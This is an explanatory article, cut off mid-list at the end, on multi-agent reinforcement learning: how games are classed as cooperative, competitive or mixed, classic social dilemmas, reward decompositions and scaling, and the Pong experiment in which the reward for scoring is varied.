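# Cooperation, competition and mixed motives in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how settings are classified and how rewards shift the balance

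## What makes a setting cooperative, competitive or mixed?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward in the long run. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where each agent's reward may depend on what the others do. The system's designer decides which events each agent is rewarded for, and this choice determines, sometimes unintentionally, whether the agents have reason to help one another, hinder one another, or do some of both.

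### The Markov game

The usual model of such a setting is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has six parts, written (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ):

- N is the number of agents.
- S is the set of states in which the environment can be.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up the joint action.
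- T is the transition function. Given the current state and the joint action, it yields the probability of each possible next state.
- Rᵢ is the reward function of agent i, which also depends on the state and the joint action.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Agent i tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward it receives t steps from now. In most experiments on cooperation, the agents see only part of the state, so the model includes an observation function for each agent. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test environments, gives every agent a view of 11 by 11 grid squares. The smallest case is the matrix game, which has one state and two agents that each make one choice, so a table of payoffs describes it completely.

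### Three classes and two meanings of "mixed"

The classification depends only on the reward functions. If all agents have the same reward function (R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N), the game is a common-reward game and is fully cooperative. If the agents' rewards add up to zero for every state and joint action, the game is zero-sum. A two-player zero-sum game is fully competitive, since whatever one player gains, the other loses. All other games are mixed.

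*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) credits this three-way division to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Game theorists had given much of their attention to zero-sum games such as chess. According to the Nobel Prize committee's account of his work (2005), Schelling argued that nearly every decision involving several people combines common and conflicting interests.

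Multi-agent reinforcement learning began with competitive settings. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman defined Markov games in general but studied only those with two players and opposite goals. He conceded that this restriction "makes it impossible to consider important phenomena such as cooperation". In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he described the paper's contribution as introducing AI researchers to a model from game theory and giving one concrete algorithm. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) defined all three classes by their reward functions. Its mixed class contains every setting that is neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive. For matrix games, the survey also calls this class general-sum, because nothing constrains the sum of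 the rewards. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) also defines the mixed class by exclusion, but it lets the rewards in a competitive game add up to any constant, not just zero, which makes no substantive difference.

Other authors use "mixed-motive" more narrowly. In *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, a mixed-motive game is one whose players have partly aligned and partly divergent objectives. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) adds that the rewards in these games create incentives to cooperate and to compete at the same time. Du and colleagues use both the broad and narrow senses in one chapter. They first describe mixed-motive systems as those in which cooperative and competitive motives coexist, and a page later equate the mixed setting with the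 general-sum framework, which places no limits on the agents' goals.

Some general-sum games are not mixed-motive in the narrow sense. Suppose two cleaning robots work in separate locked rooms and each receives a reward for its own floor. Their rewards are neither identical nor opposed, so the game is general-sum, but neither robot can affect the other's reward. Or suppose one agent always receives twice what the other receives. Their reward functions differ, but the agents never disagree about which outcome is better. It is clearer to use "general-sum" for the wide class and "mixed-motive" for games in which interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

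Zero-sum games with three or more players are not always purely competitive, because two players can ally and gain at the expense of a third. Buşoniu and colleagues observe that work on competitive learning mostly covers two-player games, where such alliances cannot form.

The mixed class is by far the largest. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, a study of networked learning agents, Gao and Ventresca (2026) report that 80.6% of the two-player games in one taxonomy are mixed-motive. This figure counts kinds of game and doesn't measure how often people or machines encounter them. Although the class is large, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), itself a collection of mixed-motive test environments, describes systematic coverage of mixed-motive settings as thinner than that of cooperative and competitive ones. Several researchers have proposed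 dividing the mixed class further because its games range from very little conflict to a great deal.

### Why the class matters for learning

In a common-reward game, every outcome has the same value for all agents. One can therefore treat the group as a single decision maker that picks joint actions, and use single-agent methods to look for the best joint policy. In practice this is difficult, because N agents with ten possible actions each have 10ᴺ joint actions, and because the shared reward does not show which agent's actions produced it. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources for a shared reward. One walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, and because the reward is positive, training reinforces walking away. Such a team can perform badly, but no agent can gain at the others' expense.

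A two-player zero-sum game has a minimax value, the highest average reward that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. To find it, one works out the worst case for each policy and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an opponent can beat any fixed choice. The policy with the best worst case picks each option at random a third of the time, which guarantees an average of 0.

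Littman built this rule into Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and tested the resulting algorithm on a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with his minimax version and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. Then he froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of the games against their challengers, where a perfect policy would have broken even. He attributed the shortfall to training that had not yet converged. Both ordinary Q-learning policies had won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent, but they won none against the challengers trained to beat them.

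In mixed games, an agent that plays only for its worst case gives up the gains from cooperation, and there is no single total that all agents want to raise. That leaves the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Every matrix game has at least one if agents may randomise, and some have several. Du and colleagues stress that mixed-motive games tend to have many poor equilibria. In independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Such agents may settle in any of these poor equilibria, and each agent's best response changes as the others learn.

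### Three small games

Three matrix games, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, show what can go wrong. The payoffs come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), and the equilibria given are those in which neither agent randomises.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect | Nash equilibria |
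|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | Exactly one defects |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the partner cooperates, an agent gets a reward of 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is thus a dominant action, one that is best whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise each agent's reward from 1 to 3. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits at least one agent and harms none. Social welfare, the sum of all rewards, is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one defects and 2 when both do, so the total is lowest when each agent chooses its dominant action.

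In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is itself an equilibrium, with a welfare of 8. An agent whose partner cooperates earns 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting, so it has no reason to defect. But cooperating is risky, because if the partner defects, a cooperator gets nothing while a defector gets 1. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when the partner cooperates more than half the time. Two agents that are clumsy and unreliable at first may therefore both learn to defect because it is safer. Once they have, neither can gain by switching to cooperation on its own, even though both would be better off if they switched together.

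In Chicken, an agent does best by cooperating with a defector (1 instead of 0) and defecting against a cooperator (4 instead of 3). In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one agent defects and gets 4 while the other cooperates and gets 1, so each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it defects. In a third equilibrium, both agents cooperate half the time. Each then averages 2, and a quarter of the rounds end in mutual defection, where both get 0.

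Leibo and colleagues name the two motives greed and fear. Greed is present when an agent gets a higher reward from exploiting a cooperator than from mutual cooperation, and fear is present when it gets a higher reward from mutual defection than from being the only cooperator. Chicken has greed, the Stag Hunt has fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Under their definition, a matrix game is a social dilemma if it has at least one of these motives and mutual cooperation is better than the alternatives in three ways. It must give each agent a higher reward than mutual defection does, give each agent a higher reward than being exploited does, and produce a higher total reward than when only one agent cooperates.

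### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single action. In most real situations, an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, over many steps and with only a partial view of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues therefore introduced the sequential social dilemma, which consists of a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperating and another set that count as defecting. The total rewards these policies earn over an episode must satisfy the same inequalities as in the matrix game. Cooperation comes in degrees, so the researcher has to decide which policies belong in each set, for instance by how often an agent attacks.

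In Gathering, one of the two test games, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward itself, but it lets an agent collect apples alone while its rival is gone. After 40 million steps of independent learning, agents fired often where apples regrew slowly or where removal lasted a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. The researchers then took peaceful policies from environments with plentiful apples and aggressive ones from environments with scarce apples, paired them in every combination, and put the average rewards in two-by-two tables. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, but some tables did not qualify.

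These results show that a game's class does not determine the behaviour that agents learn in it. Every version of Gathering rewards whichever agent collects the apple, so every version is general-sum. Whether a version contains a dilemma also depends on the transition function, because the regrowth rate changes how much an agent gains from aggression. Behaviour depends on the learner too. Under fixed rules, agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack, where two wolves get more reward by capturing prey together. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Their default networks had two layers of 32 units, tiny by present standards, so I would not expect the effect to run in the same direction for every modern agent.

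### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two larger environments appear in most experiments on this subject. Both are grids where agents collect apples, and each apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it.

Clean Up is a game about maintaining a public good. Apples grow in an orchard, and pollution builds up in a river some distance away. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once pollution covers 40% of it. Agents can only clean at short range, so they have to leave the orchard to do it, and they earn no reward for cleaning. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the orchard while another agent cleans. In the version used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), each episode starts with pollution just past the 40% limit, so nobody earns anything unless someone cleans.

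In Commons Harvest, agents must avoid exhausting a shared supply of apples. An eaten apple is more likely to regrow when more apples remain near it, and once a patch is empty nothing grows there again. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the Melting Pot suite of test environments, the chance of regrowth in each step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby and 0.001 with only one, so the average wait is 40 steps in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The agent that takes an apple gets all of it, but slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone.

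Versions of the game differ, and a score from one is a poor guide to a score from another. In particular, a hit from the beam reduces the target's reward in one version, while in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) it temporarily removes the target from the game.

| Rule | Hughes and colleagues | Melting Pot suite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 | 7 |
| Regrowth chance per step in Harvest with 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more apples nearby | 0, 0.005, 0.02, 0.05 | 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.025 |
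| Effect of the beam in Clean Up | Costs the user 1 and the target 50 | Removes the target for 50 steps |

Guo and colleagues have since rebuilt both environments so that agents train at least 50 times faster than with the Melting Pot baselines. Their version of Commons Harvest has three layouts: an open field, rooms with one entrance, which a single agent can defend, and rooms with two entrances, which take two agents to defend.

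In Commons Harvest, the number of agents alone can determine whether they sustain or deplete the apple patches. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on their individual rewards and added players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped the patches early and the total reward collapsed. As the group grew, each agent still kept every apple it picked but bore a smaller share of the damage from overharvesting.

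To check that the two environments are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams, which plot what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. They created cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and defectors in Clean Up by removing some agents' ability to clean. Their conditions extend the two-player ones. Agents must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than a lone cooperator earns among defectors. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. Willis and colleagues also require that each agent's switch from defecting to cooperating raises social welfare. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) drew the diagrams for its two environments, which have hidden rules, by telling a language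 model to care either about the group or only about its own score. The diagrams again met the conditions.

### Stability, efficiency, equality and exploitation

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In a matrix game, this can be checked directly from the payoff table. Clean Up has far too many possible policies to check this way, so a practical test, similar to Littman's challengers, is to freeze the other agents, retrain one, and see whether it earns more reward. If it does, the outcome was unstable, but a failure to improve doesn't prove stability because the search may have missed a better policy.

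An outcome is efficient if social welfare is high. The maximum welfare is known to be 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but is unknown for a seven-agent orchard, so judging efficiency there requires a benchmark. Willis and colleagues start with the welfare that agents reach when they train on a shared team reward. This can be below the true maximum, because a team reward makes it hard for each agent to learn what its own actions contributed.

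Equality needs its own measure, since a sum is blind to who receives it. Hughes and colleagues use

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the total reward of agent i over an episode. This is one minus the Gini coefficient, the common statistic of income inequality. As long as no total is negative, E runs from 1, when all agents receive the same, down to 1/N, when one agent takes everything; for two agents the floor is therefore 0.5. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores a perfect 1, and the unequal equilibrium of Chicken scores 0.7, although its welfare is 5 and that of mutual defection only 2.

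Exploitation means gaining at the expense of an agent that continues to cooperate. It is identified by the cooperator's loss when its partner defects, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a drop from 3 to 0. Total welfare can obscure this loss, since one-sided defection in that game yields a total of 4, twice that of mutual defection. Exploitation can also be stable. In Chicken, the exploited agent receives 1 but would receive 0 if it also defected, so it does better to keep cooperating.

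## Are three classes enough?

A single class describes a two-agent game reasonably well. With more agents, one agent can share interests with some and have opposing interests to others, which a single label for the whole game doesn't show. Even with two agents, the mixed class is too broad to show how much conflict a game contains. Some finer descriptions treat each pair of agents separately, and others split the rewards into cooperative and competitive parts.

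### Teams

Suppose two teams compete, and each agent receives 1 if its team wins and −1 if it loses. Teammates have identical rewards and opponents have opposite ones. With two agents on each side, two of the six pairs are cooperative and four are competitive, and the game is zero-sum because the four rewards add up to zero. With three agents against one, the total is 2 or −2, so the game is general-sum, although every pair is still either fully aligned or fully opposed. Du and colleagues classify a zero-sum competition between two teams as mixed because it combines cooperative and competitive relations. Stating the relation for each pair is more informative than assigning the whole game to one class.

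*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents several games of this kind, in which agents move around a two-dimensional plane with landmarks. In the predator-prey game, slow predators chase faster prey, and each collision rewards the predators and penalises the prey. In physical deception, a team gains when any member gets close to a target landmark and loses when an adversary does. The adversary also wants to reach the target but doesn't know which landmark it is, so the team does best to spread out over all of them. Even these opponents are only partly in conflict, because the adversary's approach hurts the team but the team's approach doesn't hurt the adversary. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that the paper does not always specify its reward model, which makes some of these relations hard to determine.

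Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, MADDPG, uses centralised training. Each agent has an actor, a network that picks actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect. During training, the critic also receives the observations and actions of all the other agents. After training, only the actors are used.

The critic eases the main difficulty of independent learning, which is that the other agents keep changing. It takes every agent's actions as input, and given those actions, the probability of the next state doesn't depend on how the other agents' policies have changed. The gain can be large. Lowe and colleagues consider a game where N agents with two actions each are rewarded only if they all choose the same one. They prove that without such a critic, the chance that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction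 shrinks in proportion to 0.5ᴺ.

But each critic learns its own agent's reward, and each actor still maximises only that reward. The method therefore works with conflicting rewards but does not resolve the conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an accurate critic would reproduce the payoff table, in which defecting is dominant, so better information would only lead the agent to defect sooner.

The experiments fit this reading, since the algorithm made agents better at whatever they were rewarded for. In a fully cooperative task, a speaker had to tell a listener which landmark to approach. MADDPG's listener reached the right one 84.0% of the time, while listeners trained with several standard single-agent methods ignored the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. The predator-prey experiments compared MADDPG with DDPG, the single-agent method it builds on. MADDPG predators caught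 DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

### A common part and an opposed part

With two agents, the rewards themselves can be split. Let A be the table of agent 1's rewards and B that of agent 2. Then

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2 and B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2.

The first term is the same for both agents and forms a common-reward game. The second enters with opposite signs and forms a zero-sum game. Every two-player game splits in this way, and in only one way. For the running Prisoner's Dilemma:

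| Agent 1, agent 2 | Rewards | Common part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | −2, 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common part, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting loses 1 whatever its partner does, so mutual cooperation is the best outcome. In the opposed part, the same switch gains the agent 2, so both agents defect. The net gain of 1 is the temptation to defect in the original game. When both agents defect, their gains in the opposed part cancel out, and each loses 2 in the common part.

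Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used this split in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) to define the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value. For agent 1, it is the highest reward in the common part plus the minimax value of the opposed part. For agent 2, the minimax value is subtracted instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest common reward is 3 and the minimax value is 0, because both agents defect in the opposed part, so each agent's coco value is 3.

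Making the game uneven changes the second term. If mutual defection gives agent 1 a reward of 2 instead of 1, and nothing else changes, defecting is still dominant for both agents, but agent 1 is in a stronger position if cooperation breaks down. The minimax value of the opposed part rises to 0.5, and the coco value becomes 3.5 for agent 1 and 2.5 for agent 2. The agents reach these values by cooperating, which earns them 3 each, and then agent 2 transfers 0.5 of its reward to agent 1.

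The coco value depends on that payment. Kalai and Kalai assumed that players can make binding agreements and transfer reward to one another. Without these, the coco value does not change behaviour, and both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma still defect. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to Markov games with side payments in an algorithm called Coco-Q. The coco value is harder to extend beyond two players, because its axioms contradict one another in larger games once one adds a mild condition about players who have no influence (Rachmilevitch, 2019).

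### Potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits games differently, dividing each one into three parts, and its method works for any number of players. The split is based only on what an agent gains by changing its own action while the others keep theirs, since these gains alone determine the equilibria.

The nonstrategic part is what an agent receives because of the others' actions, regardless of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent averages 3.5 over its two actions if its partner cooperates and 0.5 if its partner defects. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.5 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating.

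In the potential part of a game, when one agent alone changes its action, its gain equals the change in a single function shared by all agents, called the potential. A game with only potential and nonstrategic parts is a potential game. It always has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, because no agent can gain by changing its action alone when the potential is at its highest.

The harmonic part covers incentives to switch actions that form a cycle. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser can always win by switching, which then gives the other agent a reason to switch. Candogan and colleagues prove that a game without a potential part always has an equilibrium in which every agent chooses all its actions with equal probability, and almost never has one without randomising.

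For two agents with two actions each, there is a simple test. Go round the four outcomes, changing one agent's action at a time, and add up the gains of whichever agent moves. If the total is zero, the game is a potential game. In any symmetric game of this size, each gain appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is always zero. All three standard social dilemmas are therefore potential games. Their potentials, setting mutual cooperation to 0, are:

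| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The peaks are the equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the peak is mutual defection, which is the worst outcome for the two agents together. Candogan and colleagues describe the potential part as capturing interactions equivalent to a common-interest game, and the harmonic part as capturing conflict. That description is correct about incentives but is a poor guide to welfare. Each agent gains 3 when its partner cooperates, and this gain comes entirely from the nonstrategic part. Without that part, mutual defection would give each agent 0.5 and mutual cooperation −0.5. The agents would still defect, but there would be no dilemma because both would be better off defecting than cooperating.

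The two decompositions thus locate the conflict in different places. The opposed part of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a zero-sum game, but it is also a potential game, because each agent has a dominant action and improving moves never form a cycle. Candogan and colleagues illustrate this overlap with a zero-sum game that has the same structure and payoffs half as large. They consider their own split more natural because it separates what affects choices from what doesn't. The common part has an advantage for judging cooperation, though, because it shows what the agents can gain together, which the potential can hide.

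Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, build on Candogan and colleagues' work to predict whether learning will reach an equilibrium. Their measure, potentialness, is the size of a game's potential part divided by the combined sizes of its potential and harmonic parts. It is 1 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 for matching pennies. They ran a standard learning algorithm on randomly generated games and found that it rarely reached an equilibrium when potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The equilibrium may still be uncooperative; in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithm reliably learned to defect.

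The measure quickly becomes hard to compute as games grow. With five actions each, the matrix involved has on the order of 10,000 entries for two agents and ten million for four. A researcher could apply the measure to a game such as Clean Up only after reducing the game to a small table of policies. The result also depends on which actions are listed. *Decomposition of games* (2019) shows that two strategically equivalent games can have quite different decompositions when one contains duplicate actions. If one agent in matching pennies has two buttons that both show heads, pressing its three buttons equally often shows heads two-thirds of the time, which the other agent can exploit. The game is then no longer purely harmonic, although neither agent can do anything new.

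### One line or two dimensions?

One way to classify games is to place each on a scale from pure competition to pure cooperation. Business researchers have debated this kind of scale in their work on "coopetition", a term Brandenburger and Nalebuff introduced for firms that cooperate and compete at once. *Coopetition-Gym v1* sums up their idea as "cooperate to grow the pie, compete to split the pie". One school accepts the single scale. Brandenburger and Nalebuff, and others after them, treat cooperation and competition as separate dimensions, so a relationship can be high or low on both. The environments in Coopetition-Gym use a single scale because the mathematical models behind them do.

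The common and opposed parts provide a test of the two views. If the common part of the Prisoner's Dilemma is multiplied by c and the opposed part by d, both positive, an agent that defects loses c and gains 2d, so it defects if 2d is greater than c. Only the ratio of d to c affects the choice, which supports the single-line view. Doubling both c and d raises the stakes but doesn't change the agents' choices.

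The stakes do matter if agents can refuse to play. Suppose each agent can take 1.5 instead of playing. Agents that expect mutual defection would refuse the original game, since they would get only 1. If all the game's rewards were doubled, they would play, because mutual defection would give them 2. Two firms deciding whether to form an alliance face a similar choice, so it makes sense that business researchers want a second dimension.

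A more serious problem for the line is that whether there is a dilemma depends on which action the opposed part favours, not just on the sizes of the two parts. Reversing the signs in the opposed part of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while keeping the common part, gives a game in which each agent receives the reward that the other one earned. Both parts are as large as before, but a lone cooperator now receives 4 and a lone defector 0, so cooperating is dominant and both agents end up with 3.

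A line between cooperation and competition therefore works well for describing changes to one game, when a designer varies only the opposed part of the rewards, but poorly for comparing different games. With more than two agents it can fail, because no single point on the line describes an agent that has both teammates and opponents.

### The trap of scale

All these descriptions depend, to different degrees, on the units used to measure rewards. For example, doubling agent 2's rewards in rock-paper-scissors gives it 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. Its preferences stay the same, and both agents should still choose each option a third of the time. But the two agents' rewards now add up to 1 when agent 2 wins and −1 when it loses, instead of always adding up to zero, so by the usual definition a purely competitive game has become general-sum.

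The remedy is to check whether rescaling the rewards would make the game zero-sum. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves that this test identifies every case of pure opposition between two players. If the players always rank outcomes in opposite order, including outcomes that involve chance, then one player's reward is the negative of the other's, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that in a broader class of games that includes these, several common algorithms behave just as they would in a hidden zero-sum game, given suitable learning rates.

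Whether the new sum means anything depends on what the rewards are. In the doubled game, the common part is highest when agent 2 wins, and the coco value is 0.5 for each agent. This is right if the rewards are money, because agent 1 can agree to lose and agent 2 can pay it 1.5 out of the 2 it wins. Both then end up with 0.5, which is better than the 0 they would average by playing. If the rewards are arbitrary points that nobody can transfer, the common interest comes only from the choice of units.

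Rescaling can also change which outcome looks efficient. Multiplying agent 2's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma by four brings the total reward to 15 for mutual cooperation and 16 when agent 2 defects on a cooperator, so exploitation maximises social welfare. The game then no longer meets Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, although both agents still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and both still defect.

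Rescaling one agent's rewards can also change the potential and harmonic parts. Doubling agent 2's rewards in the Stag Hunt doesn't change its equilibria, but the gains around the four outcomes add up to 2 instead of 0. The game now has a harmonic part, and its potentialness falls from 1 to 0.75.

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, remove the scale of each player's payoffs and any bonus that depends only on the other player's action, because neither affects the equilibria. Two angles are then enough to describe any nontrivial game with two players and two actions each, whereas the full payoff table needs eight numbers. But removing that bonus, which is the nonstrategic part of the payoff, also removes the difference between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which defecting is good for everyone.

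An older approach keeps that difference. It records only how each player ranks the four outcomes. Marris and colleagues recount that this gives 78 distinct games if there are no ties and 726 if ties are allowed. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the rankings, which still show that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, though not by how much.

| Description | Doubling one agent's rewards | Adding a bonus that depends only on the partner's action |
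|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | No change | No change |
| Rankings of outcomes, Pareto improvements | No change | Can change |
| Potential and harmonic parts | Can change | No change |
| Zero-sum test, common and opposed parts, coco value | Can change | Can change |
| Social welfare, equality | Can change | Can change |

Any measure that adds or compares rewards across agents needs comparable units. One such measure is the price of anarchy, which compares the total reward at an equilibrium with the best possible total. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the designer makes rewards comparable by setting every apple's value to 1 for whoever eats it. Rewards have no natural common unit when one agent's depends on distance to a landmark and another's on collisions. If agents can pass reward to one another, the transfer rule sets the exchange rate, because a unit counts the same for the agent that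 gives it and the agent that receives it.

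## What happens when rewards are shifted step by step from competition to cooperation?

A designer can change only the rewards in an environment, a little at a time, to see whether behaviour changes gradually or suddenly. Researchers have done this with two agents playing Pong, with teams of five in a far more complex video game, and with twenty small games modelled on business relationships.

### Pong with an adjustable reward for scoring

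In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two agents to play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to keep the ball from getting past. Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from screen images how much reward each action will bring. The agent that missed the ball always received −1, and the agent that scored received ρ, which the researchers set to one of nine values from 1 to −1.

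| | Left agent scores | Right agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right agent's reward | −1 | ρ |

With ρ = 1 this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. With ρ = −1 both agents lose 1 whenever the ball goes out, which makes it a common-reward game. In between, the rewards for each point can be split into a common part of (ρ − 1)/2, which both agents receive, and an opposed part of (ρ + 1)/2, which the scorer gains and the other agent loses. The sizes of the two parts add up to 1, so lowering ρ shrinks the opposed part and enlarges the common part by the same amount.

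The common part is also the average reward per point for two equally skilled agents. It is negative whenever ρ is below 1, so both agents would then be better off if no points were played.

After 12.5 million steps of training, each pair played ten test games. The table gives the averages and, for rally length, the spread across the ten games.

| ρ | Common part | Opposed part | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
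|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.625 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | −0.625 | 0.375 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | −0.875 | 0.125 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
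| −1 | −1 | 0 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

As ρ fell, rally length first dropped from about 7 hits to about 4, then recovered slowly. At ρ = −0.5, the common part of the reward was three times as large as the opposed part, yet rallies were still shorter than in zero-sum Pong. At the next lower value of ρ, the average rally became 66 times longer.

Rally length is an imperfect sign of cooperation, since two skilled opponents also return the ball many times. Wall bounces help distinguish the two cases, because competing agents tend to hit the ball at sharp angles. These bounces were already less frequent at ρ = −0.5 and almost disappeared at −0.75.

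In the longest rallies, both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth, which could keep it in play indefinitely. The test included occasional random moves, but at the edge these could push a paddle in only one direction, and the agent moved back on its next step. The pair did not always get into position, so the averages at −0.75 and −1 combine ordinary rallies with extremely long ones, which explains the very large spreads.

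In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) worked out how equally skilled agents should play at each value of ρ. Once the ball is in play, an agent should always try to score if ρ is 0 or more. If ρ is between −1 and 0, the best outcome is an endless rally, but only agents that rarely miss can achieve it. If the rally will soon end anyway, an agent does better to score and receive ρ than to miss and receive −1. The advantage of scoring is 1 + ρ, which is 0.5 at ρ = −0.5 and 0.25 at ρ = −0.75. The incentive to attack shrinks steadily as ρ falls, while the value of cooperating depends on how long the agents can keep a rally going. That would explain why a small change in ρ produced such a large change in behaviour.

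Serving changed at a different value of ρ. After each point, the scorer has to press a button to put the ball back in play. If it never chooses to, random actions restart the game after about 400 frames on average. Every pair with ρ at or below 0 took about this long or longer, because a new point could bring only a penalty or, at best, no reward. At ρ = 0, the agents avoided starting points but still had an incentive to compete once one had begun. The researchers wanted a reward scheme that would keep the ball in play, but agents could also avoid the penalty for losing the ball by not serving.

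The long waits may also help explain the dip in rally length around ρ = 0. Agents that spend much of their training waiting for a serve get less practice at returning the ball. The weaker incentive to win each point is another possible cause, and the experiment does not separate the two.

The experiment has several other limits:

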